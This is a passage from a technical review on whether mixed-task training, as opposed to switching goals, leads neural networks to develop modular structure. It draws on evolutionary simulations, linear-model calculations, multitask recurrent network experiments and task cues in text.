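Rare combinations of subtasks can make a check for connected support misleading. In a corpus of billions of passages, almost any two subtasks will appear together somewhere, so the check will nearly always succeed. The proof by Schug and colleagues assumes unlimited data from every kind of task, so a single combination is enough to link two otherwise separate groups of subtasks. In a real run, a combination that occurs three times has almost no influence on the weights. A better check would count a link only above some minimum frequency and test whether separate groups reappear as that minimum rises.

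Small samples produce the opposite error. A combination absent from a random sample of a million passages could still occur about three times per million passages, or about 27,000 times in a corpus of nine billion.

Duplicated documents inflate recurrence without adding recombination. Ten thousand copies of one web page add 10,000 occurrences of each of its subtasks, always alongside the same other subtasks, which makes them look more tightly bound than they are in the rest of the corpus. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) builds a related point into its version of the quantization model, in which repeated passes over the same text create no new rare skills, so the number of unique tokens limits learning. Exact copies are easy to remove before counting, but templates are harder. A shop may have 50,000 product pages that differ only in the name and the price, so each page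 is a new string of tokens but needs the same subtasks. An analyst can count each template once, but must then decide how different two pages have to be to count separately.

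## Whether a fixed mixture of tasks does the work of switching goals

Even if a corpus recombines its subtasks as thoroughly as Kashtan and Alon's simulations require, the timing differs. Their circuits evolved toward one goal at a time, whereas a language model in pretraining trains on many kinds of text in every gradient step. If the switching itself produces modules, shuffled text lacks that cause. But if modules come from having to satisfy several related goals, switching is just one way to impose that requirement, and a mixture loss might work equally well.

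The 2009 model by Kashtan and colleagues is simple enough to solve exactly. The solution supports the idea that a fixed mixture of tasks can replace switching goals, but for a reason that only partly applies to language models.

### Two goals for a two-by-two matrix

The thing that evolves in this model is a matrix $A$, a grid of numbers that converts a list of inputs $v$ into a list of outputs $Av$. With two inputs and two outputs it has four entries:

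$$A=\begin{pmatrix}a_{11}&a_{12}\\a_{21}&a_{22}\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first output is $a_{11}$ times the first input plus $a_{12}$ times the second, and the second output is $a_{21}$ times the first input plus $a_{22}$ times the second. If $a_{12}$ and $a_{21}$ are both zero, each output depends on only one input, and the matrix is modular.

A goal consists of an input $v$ and the output $u$ that it should produce. Fitness falls with the squared error and with the size of the entries:

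$$F(A)=F_0-\lVert Av-u\rVert^2-\varepsilon\sum_{i,j}a_{ij}^2.$$

Here $F_0$ is the highest possible benefit, and $\varepsilon$ is small because a correct output matters more to an organism than saving resources on its parts. With the sign reversed, this is an ordinary training loss made up of a squared error plus weight decay. Kashtan and colleagues also let each entry change at a rate proportional to the slope of the fitness, which amounts to gradient descent. The model is therefore closer to neural network training than the evolving circuits were, although a genetic algorithm gave similar results.

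The same-sign goal is to map the input (1, 1) to the output (1, 1). The first output is correct whenever $a_{11}+a_{12}=1$, so the solutions for the first row form a line. The modular solution, $a_{11}=1$ and $a_{12}=0$, has squared entries that add up to 1. Setting both entries to ½ gives the same output and lowers that sum to ½. The same holds for the second row. The best matrix for this goal therefore has ½ in every position and a penalty of $\varepsilon$, while the modular solution, the identity matrix, has a penalty of $2\varepsilon$.

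Suppose we add an opposite-sign goal, in which (1, −1) should produce (1, −1). On its own, this goal also has a non-modular optimum, with ½ on the diagonal and −½ elsewhere. But a matrix that meets both goals must satisfy $a_{11}+a_{12}=1$ and $a_{11}-a_{12}=1$, and the only solution is $a_{11}=1$, $a_{12}=0$. The second row also has a single solution, $a_{21}=0$ and $a_{22}=1$, so only the identity matrix meets both goals exactly.

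Suppose that the two goals alternate and each stays in force for a short time $\tau$. If $r$ is the rate of evolution, the change in $A$ over one full cycle is

$$\Delta A\approx r\tau\,\nabla F_{\text{same}}(A)+r\tau\,\nabla F_{\text{opp}}(A)=2r\tau\,\nabla\!\left[\tfrac12F_{\text{same}}(A)+\tfrac12F_{\text{opp}}(A)\right].$$

The approximation holds because $A$ changes little during one goal period, so both slopes apply at nearly the same point. The bracket on the right is the average fitness. A population under very fast switching therefore climbs the same average fitness as one that faces both goals at once with equal weight. The negative of this average is a mixture loss, and its optimum is the identity matrix divided by $1+\varepsilon$, or about 0.99 times the identity when $\varepsilon$ is 0.01.

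The mixture also reproduces the speed-up. Under one goal, the matrix moves quickly to the line of correct solutions and then slowly along it towards the one with the lowest penalty, at a rate of $2\varepsilon$. Under both goals together there is no such line, and the slowest rate is $2(1+\varepsilon)$. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, these rates are 0.02 and 2.02, about a hundredfold difference. Switching can be fairly slow and still give the modular result, provided that each goal lasts much less than $1/\varepsilon$. If each goal lasts much longer than that, the matrix has time to drift to the non-modular optimum of the current goal.

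A fixed mixture of goals leads to whatever solution satisfies all of them together, whether or not it is modular. Kashtan and colleagues found that two randomly chosen goals in three or more dimensions usually have no common solution, and the matrix then settles on a poor compromise. Occasionally two random goals share a non-modular solution, and evolution finds it just as fast. When the goals share modules, the blocks in the evolved matrix match the correlations between inputs and outputs across all the goals combined. Those correlations depend only on the pooled examples, so shuffling does not change them.

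### When one goal is rare

The calculation above gives each goal a half share, but tasks make up very unequal shares of text. Kashtan and colleagues note that unequal periods lead to a weighted average, and that the modular result fails if one goal takes up nearly all the time. Their equations can also be used to calculate how rare a goal can be before the result fails, though the formula and figures below do not come from their paper.

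Give the same-sign goal a weight of $p$ and the opposite-sign goal a weight of $1-p$. Setting the slope of the weighted fitness to zero gives

$$A=M(M+\varepsilon I)^{-1},\qquad M=\begin{pmatrix}1&2p-1\\2p-1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. For $\varepsilon=0.01$ the results are:

| Share of the opposite-sign goal | Diagonal entries | Off-diagonal entries | Output for the input (1, −1) |
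|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.99 | 0.00 | (0.99, −0.99) |
| 10% | 0.97 | 0.02 | (0.95, −0.95) |
| 1% | 0.83 | 0.16 | (0.67, −0.67) |
| 0.1% | 0.58 | 0.41 | (0.17, −0.17) |

A nine-to-one mixture works almost as well as an equal one. When the rare goal's share is one in a thousand, the matrix is close to the solution for the same-sign goal alone, with ½ in every position, and the system has mostly failed to learn the rare goal (last column). The rare goal produces separation only to the extent that the system learns it.

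The output for the rare input reaches half its correct size when the goal's share is $\varepsilon/2$, which is 0.5% here. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.0001, a share of 0.1% would be enough for an output of 0.95. The effect of rarity therefore depends on the size of the weight penalty, so the percentages in the table don't apply to a language model. But a few recipes that divide flour, among a million shop receipts, may still reduce the loss too little to make a network separate division from price formatting.

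### Many structures for one function

In the linear model, any system that computes the right function also has the right structure, because two independent inputs and their outputs determine all four entries of the matrix. With a second layer, a system can compute the right function without having the right structure.

Suppose that a network multiplies its input by one matrix and then multiplies the result by another. If both are the identity matrix, each input has its own channel all the way through. Now suppose instead that both are

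$$H=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first layer mixes the two inputs completely and the second separates them again, because $H$ times $H$ is the identity. The two networks give the same output for every input, so accuracy cannot favour either one, whatever the mixture of examples or the schedule for presenting them. Weight decay does not favour either, since the squared weights add up to 4 in both. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights would favour the network with separate channels, where the total is 4, over the mixed one, where it is about 5.7.

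Logic circuits can also compute the same function with or without modular structure. Kashtan and colleagues show a non-modular circuit of 10 NAND gates that computes G1, the goal that joins two XORs with an AND, and a modular circuit that needs 11. A mixture loss that depends only on the outputs would be the same for both, and a penalty on size would favour the non-modular one. *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* (Kashtan, Parter and colleagues, 2009) used an optimisation algorithm to generate about 300 circuits that all computed G1 perfectly but varied widely in modularity.

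Kashtan and colleagues acknowledged a related limit of the linear model, which is that it can satisfy all its goals at the same time, "a feature not possible for nonlinear systems". Their circuits cannot do this because G1 and G2 require different outputs from the same inputs, but a network that can tell its tasks apart does not face this obstacle. Experiments are then needed to determine whether joint training gives such a network modules.

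Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) tested this fairly directly in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 300 units on five tasks at once, from random initial weights and with no curriculum. Each input contained two binary numbers, $a$ and $b$, and the network had to compute $a+b$, $ab$, $a^2$, $b^2$ and $a(a+b)$, with a separate set of outputs for each. They then switched off one weight at a time to measure how much each task depended on it. For each task, they kept the weights that mattered most, removed the rest and checked what the reduced network could still do.

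With only the five-task loss, the parts that Shi and colleagues extracted were large and diffuse and did not fully preserve performance on their own tasks. With a strong enough penalty on the absolute size of the weights, the parts became compact, kept nearly all the accuracy on their own tasks and did worse on the others. Shi and colleagues also scored how far each important weight served a single task. After 5,000 passes through the data, the median score in the deepest of the three blocks of hidden-layer weights was 0.28 without a penalty and 0.88 with one. The first block stayed much less specialised, perhaps because all five tasks need the same early processing of $a$ and $b$.

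A squared penalty, which weight decay resembles, did not have this effect. It left larger parts that preserved their tasks less well, with less specialisation in the deeper layers. This fits the two-layer example and is evidence against the idea that a mixture loss with ordinary weight decay is enough to produce modules.

Shi and colleagues also changed the mixture by giving one task five times the weight of each of the others, with the penalty in place. Extra weight on $ab$ or $a(a+b)$ improved accuracy on all five tasks. Extra weight on $a^2$ or $b^2$ helped that task and hurt the others on average, and extra weight on $a+b$ hurt even $a+b$. The favoured task did not simply take over network weights from the rest. Even with five small tasks, the effect of a mixture on a network's parts is hard to predict from the proportions alone.

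These experiments measure functional specialization, meaning that different weights matter for different tasks. It is harder to show that a network reuses components. Shi and colleagues computed $a(a+b)$ with substantial accuracy by feeding the output of the extracted addition part into the extracted multiplication part, without retraining. The parts can therefore work together when a researcher connects them, but the original network may compute $a(a+b)$ another way. The tasks also had separate outputs that the designers had labelled, which next-token prediction does not provide.

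Even the design of a single unit can change the structure that joint training produces. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) trained recurrent networks on 11 cognitive tasks, including working memory and perceptual decisions, using either softplus or tanh as the function that converts a unit's total input into its output. It reports that with softplus, units fell into clusters by task, and disabling a cluster damaged tasks selectively. With tanh, only 30% of units were specialised, and most contributed about equally to both of the tasks under comparison. The tanh networks still separated the two tasks, but along directions that each combined many units, so an analysis of single units alone would have found modules only in the softplus networks.

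### One network that must do several things

The best evidence in the evolution literature that modules can arise without switching goals comes from *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, which simulated gene networks that each had to produce several activity patterns. Each network had ten genes that turned one another on and off. For the first 500 generations, selection favoured networks that settled into one pattern of active genes. For the next 1,500, it favoured networks that could produce both that pattern and a new one, which differed from it in five of the ten genes.

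Espinosa-Soto and Wagner defined fitness as the average score over the required patterns, which is effectively a mixture loss. Modularity rose in most of the 200 populations. In one example, normalised modularity rose from −0.1 to 0.7. The five genes whose state stayed the same across patterns tended to form one module and the five whose state changed tended to form another, so the two groups interfered less with each other. The increase lasted for at least 10,000 more generations, and adding a third pattern raised modularity further.

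When the new pattern reversed all ten genes, populations evolved to produce both patterns but did not become more modular. Kashtan and Alon's random goals similarly did not produce modules. In both studies, modules appeared only when the demands shared some parts and differed in others.

This is the closest precedent for a shuffled corpus, but it differs from pretraining. The patterns arrived in stages, and each run of a network started from a state resembling the pattern it had to produce, so the starting state worked as a task cue. Every gene was also part of the output, so there were no hidden units, and the required patterns constrained the wiring much more tightly than text constrains the inside of a deep network. The result may therefore share some of the weakness of the linear model.

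The mutation rule in these simulations also kept networks sparse, with two or three regulators per gene, which might have raised modularity by itself. Espinosa-Soto (2018) tested this in *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* and found that sparseness was neither necessary nor sufficient for modularity, but amplified the effect of selecting for additional patterns. Similarly, Shi and colleagues found that a mixture of tasks raised modularity much less in trained networks without their penalty.

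An environment can contain varied goals without requiring any one network to meet them all. Kashtan, Parter and colleagues placed 1,000 circuits in each of four localities and gave each locality a different goal built from the same subtasks. All four goals applied at the same time, and a tenth of each population migrated every generation. The circuits' average modularity score was 0.16, about the same as when all four localities had an identical goal. Each population had specialized in its own locality's goal and did not need to meet the others.

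Modules did appear when a randomly chosen population died out every 100 generations and immigrants from neighbouring localities replaced it. The average modularity score rose to 0.40, even though the modular circuits were on average one gate larger, which lowered their fitness. Kashtan, Parter and colleagues found that the survivors' ancestral line moved to a new locality less than once in 10,000 generations without extinctions, but about every 260 generations with them. The ancestors of those survivors had therefore faced changing goals, although each locality's goal stayed fixed. A language model is in neither situation, because it has to meet all the goals itself rather than move between them or stay with one.

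### How often a subtask appears in training

In the linear model, a fixed mixture of tasks is equivalent to very fast switching between them. Whether pretraining is better described as a mixture or as switching still matters for rare subtasks, which may be absent from many batches.

A batch of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens contains about 2 million tokens, less than half the size of the batches that Donaghy and colleagues used. A subtask that occurs in one sequence per hundred will appear about ten times per step on average. With random shuffling, the number usually varies between about 7 and 13, and only around one step in 30,000 contains no example, so a subtask this common is almost always part of the goal.

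In batches of 1,024 sequences, a subtask that occurs in one sequence per 100,000 appears about once every 98 steps, at irregular intervals. When it appears, it contributes about 0.1% of the batch's loss. This is a much smaller change than a goal switch in Kashtan and Alon's simulations, which replaced the whole fitness function. The averaging argument also applies here as long as the weights change little over 98 steps, which is more plausible late in a run, when updates are usually smaller, than at the start.

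For most purposes, shuffled pretraining is a mixture with some noise. Rare subtasks are at a disadvantage mainly because they have little weight in the mixture, like the opposite-sign goal in the last row of the table.

### What slow switching adds

Switching goals rewards systems that adapt quickly after a change, which a mixture loss cannot do. In *Facilitated Variation*, Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008) evolved logic circuits for 100,000 generations while changing the goal every 20 generations, and compared them with circuits evolved under one fixed goal. When the goal switched back to an earlier one, the circuits evolved under changing goals usually needed only one or two mutations to adapt. The fixed-goal circuits took about a dozen times as many generations and five times as many mutations to adapt when their goal changed.

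Both kinds of circuit could perform their current goal perfectly, but switching had moved populations close to the solutions of earlier goals, as Kashtan and Alon had suggested. When Parter and colleagues then held the goal constant and applied a slight pressure for small circuits, the advantage declined within a few tens of generations.

A mixture loss depends only on current performance, so two networks that perform equally well get the same loss even if one could learn a new task in one step and the other would need a thousand. Fast adaptation could still arise as a side effect. After selection for three patterns at once, Espinosa-Soto and Wagner's populations acquired a fourth much faster if it recombined the existing modules than if it was random, although the fitness function had not rewarded fast adaptation.

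Selection for fast adaptation does not always produce modules, either. The host–parasite networks in *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* did not become modular, but they became very good at reversing their pattern of gene activity, and roughly 8% of mutations could trigger a full reversal. The sensitive connections were spread throughout the network, and new ones appeared elsewhere as mutations used up the old ones. In *The variability of evolvability*, the outcome varied even between pairs of goals. For some pairs, populations found solutions that improved both goals together, while for others they improved one goal at a time and became faster at switching between them.

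The length of the goal period also matters more in nonlinear systems than in the linear model. Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017), in *How evolution learns to generalise*, evolved simulated gene networks for 24 million generations, alternating between three target patterns from a family of eight. All eight patterns were combinations of the same four modules. The results depended strongly on the length of the goal period:

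| Goal period (generations) | Patterns the networks came to produce |
|---|---|
| 2 | One pattern, which matched none of the three targets and combined their most common features |
| 40,000 | All three targets and three new members of the family |
| 4,000,000 | Only the first target |

In the first row, fast switching had the same effect as averaging, as the linear model predicts, but the average was a compromise that met no goal exactly. Similarly, the circuits of Kashtan, Parter and colleagues typically solved none of the four goals when more than 70% of each population migrated every generation. *Roadmap on biology in time varying environments* describes a comparable case in the immune system, where antibodies that recognise many variants of a virus or other target can evolve when the variants alternate at an intermediate pace, but not when they alternate very fast or very slowly.

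These failures are probably less relevant to language models than they seem. The compromises arise because the goals conflict and the system cannot tell which one applies. In text, the input can show which task applies, since a Python file looks very different from a contract. When it does, averaging over tasks does not have to produce a compromise.

Switching goals did not by itself lead the networks of Kouvaris and colleagues to produce the whole family at any period. They did so only with a period of 20,000 generations and a penalty on the absolute size of connections. A squared penalty helped only a little. This agrees with what Shi and colleagues found under joint training, without switching. The form of the penalty mattered a great deal in both experiments, so a comparison of schedules that ignores the penalty could easily credit switching with the penalty's effect.

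### The parts of training that do switch

The mixture of tasks changes during a language model's training. Some developers present different kinds of text in a planned order, called a curriculum, or end pretraining with a period rich in code and mathematics. Fine-tuning then uses a much narrower set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely, so the loss changes as well as the data.

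Changes to the mixture during pretraining are often gradual, like the continuous adjustments in *Motif 3*. The table for the linear model suggests that such changes may have little effect on structure as long as every task keeps a substantial share. Reducing the opposite-sign goal's share from 50% to 10% changes the diagonal entries only from 0.99 to 0.97. A period that nearly eliminates some kinds of text would be closer to a true switch.

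Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change the goal more abruptly, but these stages are few and seldom alternate. Jurafsky and Martin's four stages involve three switches, with no return to pretraining. Parter and colleagues' circuits went through about 5,000 switches and met the same goals repeatedly. Parter and colleagues note that very rare switching is equivalent to a succession of fixed goals, under which modules either do not evolve or decay. If a developer mixes many kinds of problem in every batch of reinforcement learning, that stage also becomes a mixture of tasks.

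The fine-tuning experiment in *CompoWorld* varied how the tasks combined, not how often the goal changed, so it does not test the effect of switching. It also measured performance without looking for modules.

Developers may also slowly select for fast adaptation when they choose pretraining recipes by how well the resulting models respond to fine-tuning. But this selection acts on recipes, and over far fewer rounds than in the simulations. Stages after pretraining also cannot explain modules that a model already has when pretraining ends.

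## What changes when the text says which task is in force

Unlike the two goals in the linear model, G1 and G2 conflict, since they require opposite outputs on eight of the 16 input patterns. Text contains similar conflicts. The start date 03/04/2026 in a lease means 3 April if the author is British and 4 March if the author is American. But a lease usually contains other evidence of its origin, such as a rent in pounds or the spelling "colour". Such evidence is a task cue, meaning information in the input that indicates which task is in force. Kashtan and Alon's circuits received no task cue.

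### One fixed function in place of two goals

The following calculation, an illustration that does not come from Kashtan and Alon, gives the loss caused by a missing cue for G1 and G2. Let $a$ stand for X XOR Y and $b$ for Z XOR W, so that G1 is $a$ AND $b$, and G2 is $a$ OR $b$. Suppose that all input patterns are equally common, that half the examples follow G1 and half follow G2, and that nothing in the input shows which goal applies. When $a$ and $b$ are equal, both goals give the same answer and a network can predict it with certainty. When they differ, G1 gives 0 and G2 gives 1, so the best prediction is 50% for each, with a loss of one bit (0.69 in the units of the pretraining loss). Since $a$ and $b$ differ on half the patterns, the average loss is at least half a bit per example, however large the network or long the training run.

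Now add a fifth input, $c$, which is 0 under G1 and 1 under G2:

| How many of $a$ and $b$ are 1 | Answer when $c=0$ (G1) | Answer when $c=1$ (G2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In every cell the answer is whichever value at least two of $a$, $b$ and $c$ share. The two goals have become a single function,

$$G(X,Y,Z,W,c)=\text{majority}(X \text{ XOR } Y,\; Z \text{ XOR } W,\; c),$$

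and a network that computes it has no loss at all. The cue is worth less when one goal is rare. If G2 governs 10% of the examples, ignoring $c$ costs 0.23 bits per example, and if it governs 1%, only 0.04 bits.

This seems to weaken the comparison with modularly varying goals (MVG). The majority function has a natural modular solution, two XORs followed by a vote, but so does G1, and circuits that evolved under G1 alone did not become modular. If text always identified its task, pretraining would resemble that fixed-goal control rather than the runs in which the goal switched.

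One could defend the comparison by arguing that the switching now happens inside the network. In the evolving circuits, mutations had to rewire the final group of gates whenever the goal changed. In a network with a cue, the value of $c$ changes what the final group computes from one input to the next, while the XOR groups keep computing the same functions. A single pretraining batch contains thousands of such changes.

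The reply shows that reusable XORs would be useful, but not that anything selects for them. Under switching goals, a circuit that needed two mutations to adapt outcompeted one that needed many, but a network with a cue never has to adapt. It could reach zero loss with one complete circuit for G1, another for G2 and a switch that $c$ controls. That would be functional specialization without component reuse, because each XOR would exist twice. It could also reach zero loss by sharing the XORs, or by computing the whole function without separable parts.

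Separate and shared circuits differ in size, however, and the difference grows as subtasks are recombined into more goals. If a goal can join any two of 20 subtasks with AND or OR, there are 380 possible goals. Separate circuits for these goals would need 760 copies of the subtasks in total, while shared circuits would need 20. Limited capacity therefore favors reusing parts even when the loss never changes. But it can also work against modularity, as it probably did when Kashtan and Alon stopped switching the goal.

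### Inferring the task from the context

Text seldom contains anything as clean as $c$. The spelling "colour" makes the British reading of a date more likely without settling it. A predictor that makes the best use of such evidence has to weigh the possible tasks:

$$p(\text{next}\mid\text{context})=\sum_{\text{tasks}}p(\text{task}\mid\text{context})\;p(\text{next}\mid\text{context},\text{task}).$$

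The first factor is the probability of each task given the text so far, and the second is the probability of the next token if that task is in force. If the evidence in the lease makes a British author 90% likely, the predictor should give "April" probability 0.9 and "March" 0.1, assuming all authors follow their national convention. The formula follows from the rules of probability alone, so it describes the outputs of any ideal predictor but not its internal structure.

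Solved examples earlier in a text are often the best cue. Suppose they all come from G1 or all from G2. An example reveals the goal if $a$ and $b$ differ, but not if they are equal. Each case occurs half the time, so after $n$ examples the goal is still unknown with probability $2^{-n}$. The unavoidable loss on the next answer is then $2^{-(n+1)}$ bits, which is half a bit with no examples, a quarter after one and 0.016 after five. Similarly, if the lease mentions 25/04 somewhere, its author puts the day first, since there is no 25th month. To use the solved examples, a network has to compute $a$ and $b$ for each of them, so the XORs are useful both for identifying the goal and for answering.

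Machine learning researchers call this ability in-context learning: a trained model infers a task from a few demonstrations in its input, while its weights stay the same. According to *Beyond Prediction* (2026), Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues interpreted it in 2021 as implicit Bayesian inference over a hidden task concept that the demonstrations share. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that this happens because pretraining minimises a loss averaged over tasks, and the best possible model for that loss approximates the weighted sum above. The model learns the inference procedure during pretraining and does not work through Bayes' rule explicitly when it reads a prompt. Trained networks can depart from this ideal, as the transformers of Raventós and colleagues did when trained on enough tasks.

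*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats a model's output as inference over hidden concepts acquired in pretraining, with each prompt making some of them more likely. *Beyond Prediction* also cites evidence that models can recognise a familiar task even when the demonstrations lack correct labels, and that learning a new pairing of inputs and labels is a separate ability. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) comes closest to a claim about internal structure. It argues that if a transformer infers a shared concept, information about the task should lie in a small set of directions in its activations. It tests this on factual relations in Llama-3-8B and reports consistent patterns for tasks across languages and for a second model, Qwen2.5-7B. A small set of directions can still involve every unit in a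 layer, so this result is compatible with a network that has no modules in its wiring.

### Networks that learn many tasks with a cue

In the closest controlled experiments, neuroscientists train one small recurrent network, which feeds its activity back into itself and so can remember, on many laboratory tasks at once. The mixture of tasks is fixed, and an extra input always correctly identifies the current task.

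*Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024) built on an earlier experiment in which a network of 256 units learned 20 tasks in random order. Its units formed about 15 clusters, each active in some of the tasks, and disabling a cluster harmed mainly the tasks that used it. One cluster served both perceptual decisions and working memory. The type of unit mattered a great deal, as it did in the recurrent networks trained on 11 tasks. The experimenters trained 256 versions of the network. More than 80% of those with softplus or ReLU units, whose outputs have no upper limit and cannot be negative, developed more than five clusters. About 80% of those with tanh or rectified tanh units had only two, the minimum the clustering method allowed.

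To find out what the clusters compute, Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on 15 tasks under 48 combinations of design choices and looked for states at which a network's activity settles. In one task, the network had to remember the direction of a stimulus through a delay. Its activity settled on a ring of stable states, and the position on the ring stored the direction. To test whether two tasks used the same ring, the researchers gradually changed the cue from one task's value to the other's and tracked the stable states. They counted the structure as shared if the states moved smoothly without vanishing. Several tasks that required remembering a direction shared one ring, and two tasks that required categorizing stimuli shared a decision boundary. A task with a delayed response in the direction opposite the stimulus and a task with an immediate response in the direction of the stimulus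 did not share the structure that handled the stimulus. The method is better at finding sharing than at ruling it out, because another route between the two cues might have revealed a connection.

A transfer test gives the best evidence of component reuse. Driscoll and colleagues first trained networks on just two tasks, one that required opposite responses and one that required memory. They then froze everything except the connections from a single new cue input and trained those connections on a new task, which was to remember a direction and, after a delay, respond in the opposite one. These networks learned the new task about as quickly and as well as networks that had first learned all 14 other tasks. When the first stage included no task with opposite responses, learning was much slower and more variable.

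Driscoll and colleagues found that networks nearly ten times as large still shared their parts, even without the noise they normally added. This weakens the argument that networks share parts to save space, at least as a complete explanation, and is more encouraging for the MVG comparison than the fixed-goal circuits were. They suggest that the networks' modular organisation came from the modular structure of the tasks, though gradient descent may also have contributed. But their networks also had penalties on weights and activity, and a cue that always made the task clear.

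Networks seem to separate tasks only as far as the tasks differ. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* describes 20 networks that each learned five decision tasks. Four tasks used largely overlapping patterns of activity, and after training the cue was nearly redundant for them. The fifth, which presented its options one after another and needed working memory, used a nearly separate set of directions in activity space. Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022) report a tendency away from specialisation in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*. As their small networks learned more and more varied tasks, more of the information was present only in combinations of units. Reuse can therefore increase while individual units become harder to assign to a particular role.

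Cued tasks also occur one at a time, which could affect what a network shares. According to Ravi, Musslick and colleagues (2020, *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask*), training on one task at a time generally leads to shared representations, which are quicker to learn. Training a network to perform several tasks simultaneously leads to separate ones, because shared units would mix up the answers. Text requires something like both. Division on a receipt and division in a recipe are never needed for the same prediction, but finding the numbers in the jam sentence and dividing them are both needed to predict the same token. By analogy, a network should share each subtask across documents and keep subtasks separate when one prediction needs several, as MVG predicts. The analogy is loose, since each of the simultaneous tasks in the paper had its own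 input and output.

### Blocks, mixtures and blurred cues

Flesch, Nagy and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*, compared mixed training with training on one task after another. Their network had 100 hidden units and accepted or rejected images of a blurred spot. The correct answer depended on the spot's horizontal position in one task and its vertical position in the other. Two input units indicated the task.

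When the network trained on randomly mixed tasks with ordinary gradient descent, it learned both tasks perfectly, and 20% of its hidden units responded only to the feature relevant to one task. When it trained on all of one task and then all of the other, it forgot the first task and developed no such units. While only one task was in force, the network could do well without the cue that identified it. The experiment did not include the repeated switching used in modularly varying goals (MVG).

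Flesch and colleagues then changed the network, because people show the opposite pattern and learn such tasks better in blocks. They made the cue "sluggish", so that its units carried over part of the signal from earlier trials. They also added a Hebbian step, which strengthens connections between units that are active together, to tie the cue to the hidden units relevant to each task. With these changes, blocked training made 41.3% of the hidden units task-selective, while mixed training left 99.4% of them task-agnostic. When tasks alternate at random, a cue that averages over recent trials barely indicates the current task, and under mixed training the network learned a single rule that was right whenever the two tasks agreed.

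Of these percentages, the 20% result is more relevant to ordinary pretraining, which has no Hebbian step, and it is evidence against the idea that mixing tasks prevents specialisation. The experiment with the sluggish cue shows that the results depend heavily on a clear cue. The nearest equivalent to a sluggish cue in pretraining is the opening of a document, where the network has little evidence about the task and may do best with a compromise.

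Dedicated cue units make the problem easier than it is in text. *Spontaneous emergence of context-dependent statistical learning in humans and neural networks* criticises earlier models for making the context artificially explicit, and uses minimally structured networks that have to discover it. Some networks can also extract the cue from an ordinary input, such as the image networks in *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, which received it as a coloured rectangle in the picture. Networks in the "rich" regime, where training substantially reshapes the internal representation, kept the tasks apart in their intermediate layers. In the "lazy" regime, where the representation changes little, every hidden layer remained task-agnostic.

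### What decides between specialised and mixed units

The form of the input matters a great deal. In *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks*, Johnston and Fusi (2024) trained networks with 200 hidden units to answer yes-or-no questions about objects with binary features. Three features mattered for the answers, four were irrelevant, and two indicated the context, which determined the rules. Similarly, a shopper chooses ripe fruit for today and less ripe fruit for later in the week.

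Johnston and Fusi varied how the input represented the features. In a *disentangled* input, each feature had its own direction, so ripeness looked the same in large fruit and small fruit. In an *unstructured* input, each combination of features had its own direction, and a large ripe fruit had nothing in common with a small ripe one. There were three outcomes:

| Input | Tasks per context | What the hidden layer contained |
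|---|---|---|
| Disentangled | One or many | Groups of units, each active in one context and nearly silent in the other |
| Unstructured | Few | No organisation by context |
| Unstructured | Many | A separate set of directions for each context, spread over the same units |

This happens because the output layer can only add up signals and apply a threshold. Given a disentangled input, it cannot weight ripeness positively in one context and negatively in the other, so the hidden layer has to break the problem into simpler pieces. Splitting it by context always works, while splitting it by another feature, such as size, works for only some tasks. For a simplified version of the problem, Johnston and Fusi give a formula for how many of these alternatives still work as tasks are added. With three relevant features, the average is two after one task and about 0.05 after ten. With an unstructured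 input, the output layer can already apply any rule, so the hidden layer has nothing to simplify.

Specialised networks learned a new context faster when it shared its rules with an old one, but unstructured networks were often faster when the rules were unrelated. In a 2026 summary, Johnston and Fusi still hold that groups of specialised units emerge only when the input is low-dimensional, meaning that it has few independent directions. *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning* similarly found that modules built in by designers made little difference to networks with high-dimensional representations but were decisive in those with low-dimensional ones.

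For a language model, the prediction depends on the input to each layer, which training itself shapes. The first layer receives a learned vector for each token, and every later layer receives what the earlier ones produced. Johnston and Fusi's results suggest specialised units wherever earlier layers have given features such as language, tense or topic their own directions. Where a layer's input mostly encodes particular phrases, the same units should serve many contexts, though even there the number of tasks in text ought to push contexts into separate directions. But their modules correspond to contexts, whereas MVG predicts modules that correspond to subtasks. A network with one group of units for receipts and another for recipes could fit their account even if each group had its own units for arithmetic division.

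*Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) addresses when two quantities get separate units. The theory assumes that units cannot have negative activity and that activity uses energy. Suppose that two uncorrelated quantities each range from −1 to 1. A unit that carries one of them needs a constant of 1 added to the signal to avoid going negative. A mixed unit, which carries their sum, needs a constant of 2 if both can be −1 at once. Energy use rises with the square of the constant, so two separate units use 1 + 1 = 2 and the mixed unit uses 4. If the two quantities are never so low together that their sum falls below −1, the mixed unit needs a constant of only 1 and uses less energy than the separate units.

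Whether two quantities get separate units therefore depends on which of their extreme combinations occur, so correlated quantities can still be separated. Dorrell and colleagues trained recurrent networks to track their own position in a room and their distance from a reward. In some rooms the reward could be anywhere, and in others it was always in one of two places. Position and reward had separate units unless every room had fixed rewards, in which case they became mixed. In other networks, removing the extreme combinations from the training data reduced modularity much more than adding correlations that left those combinations in place.

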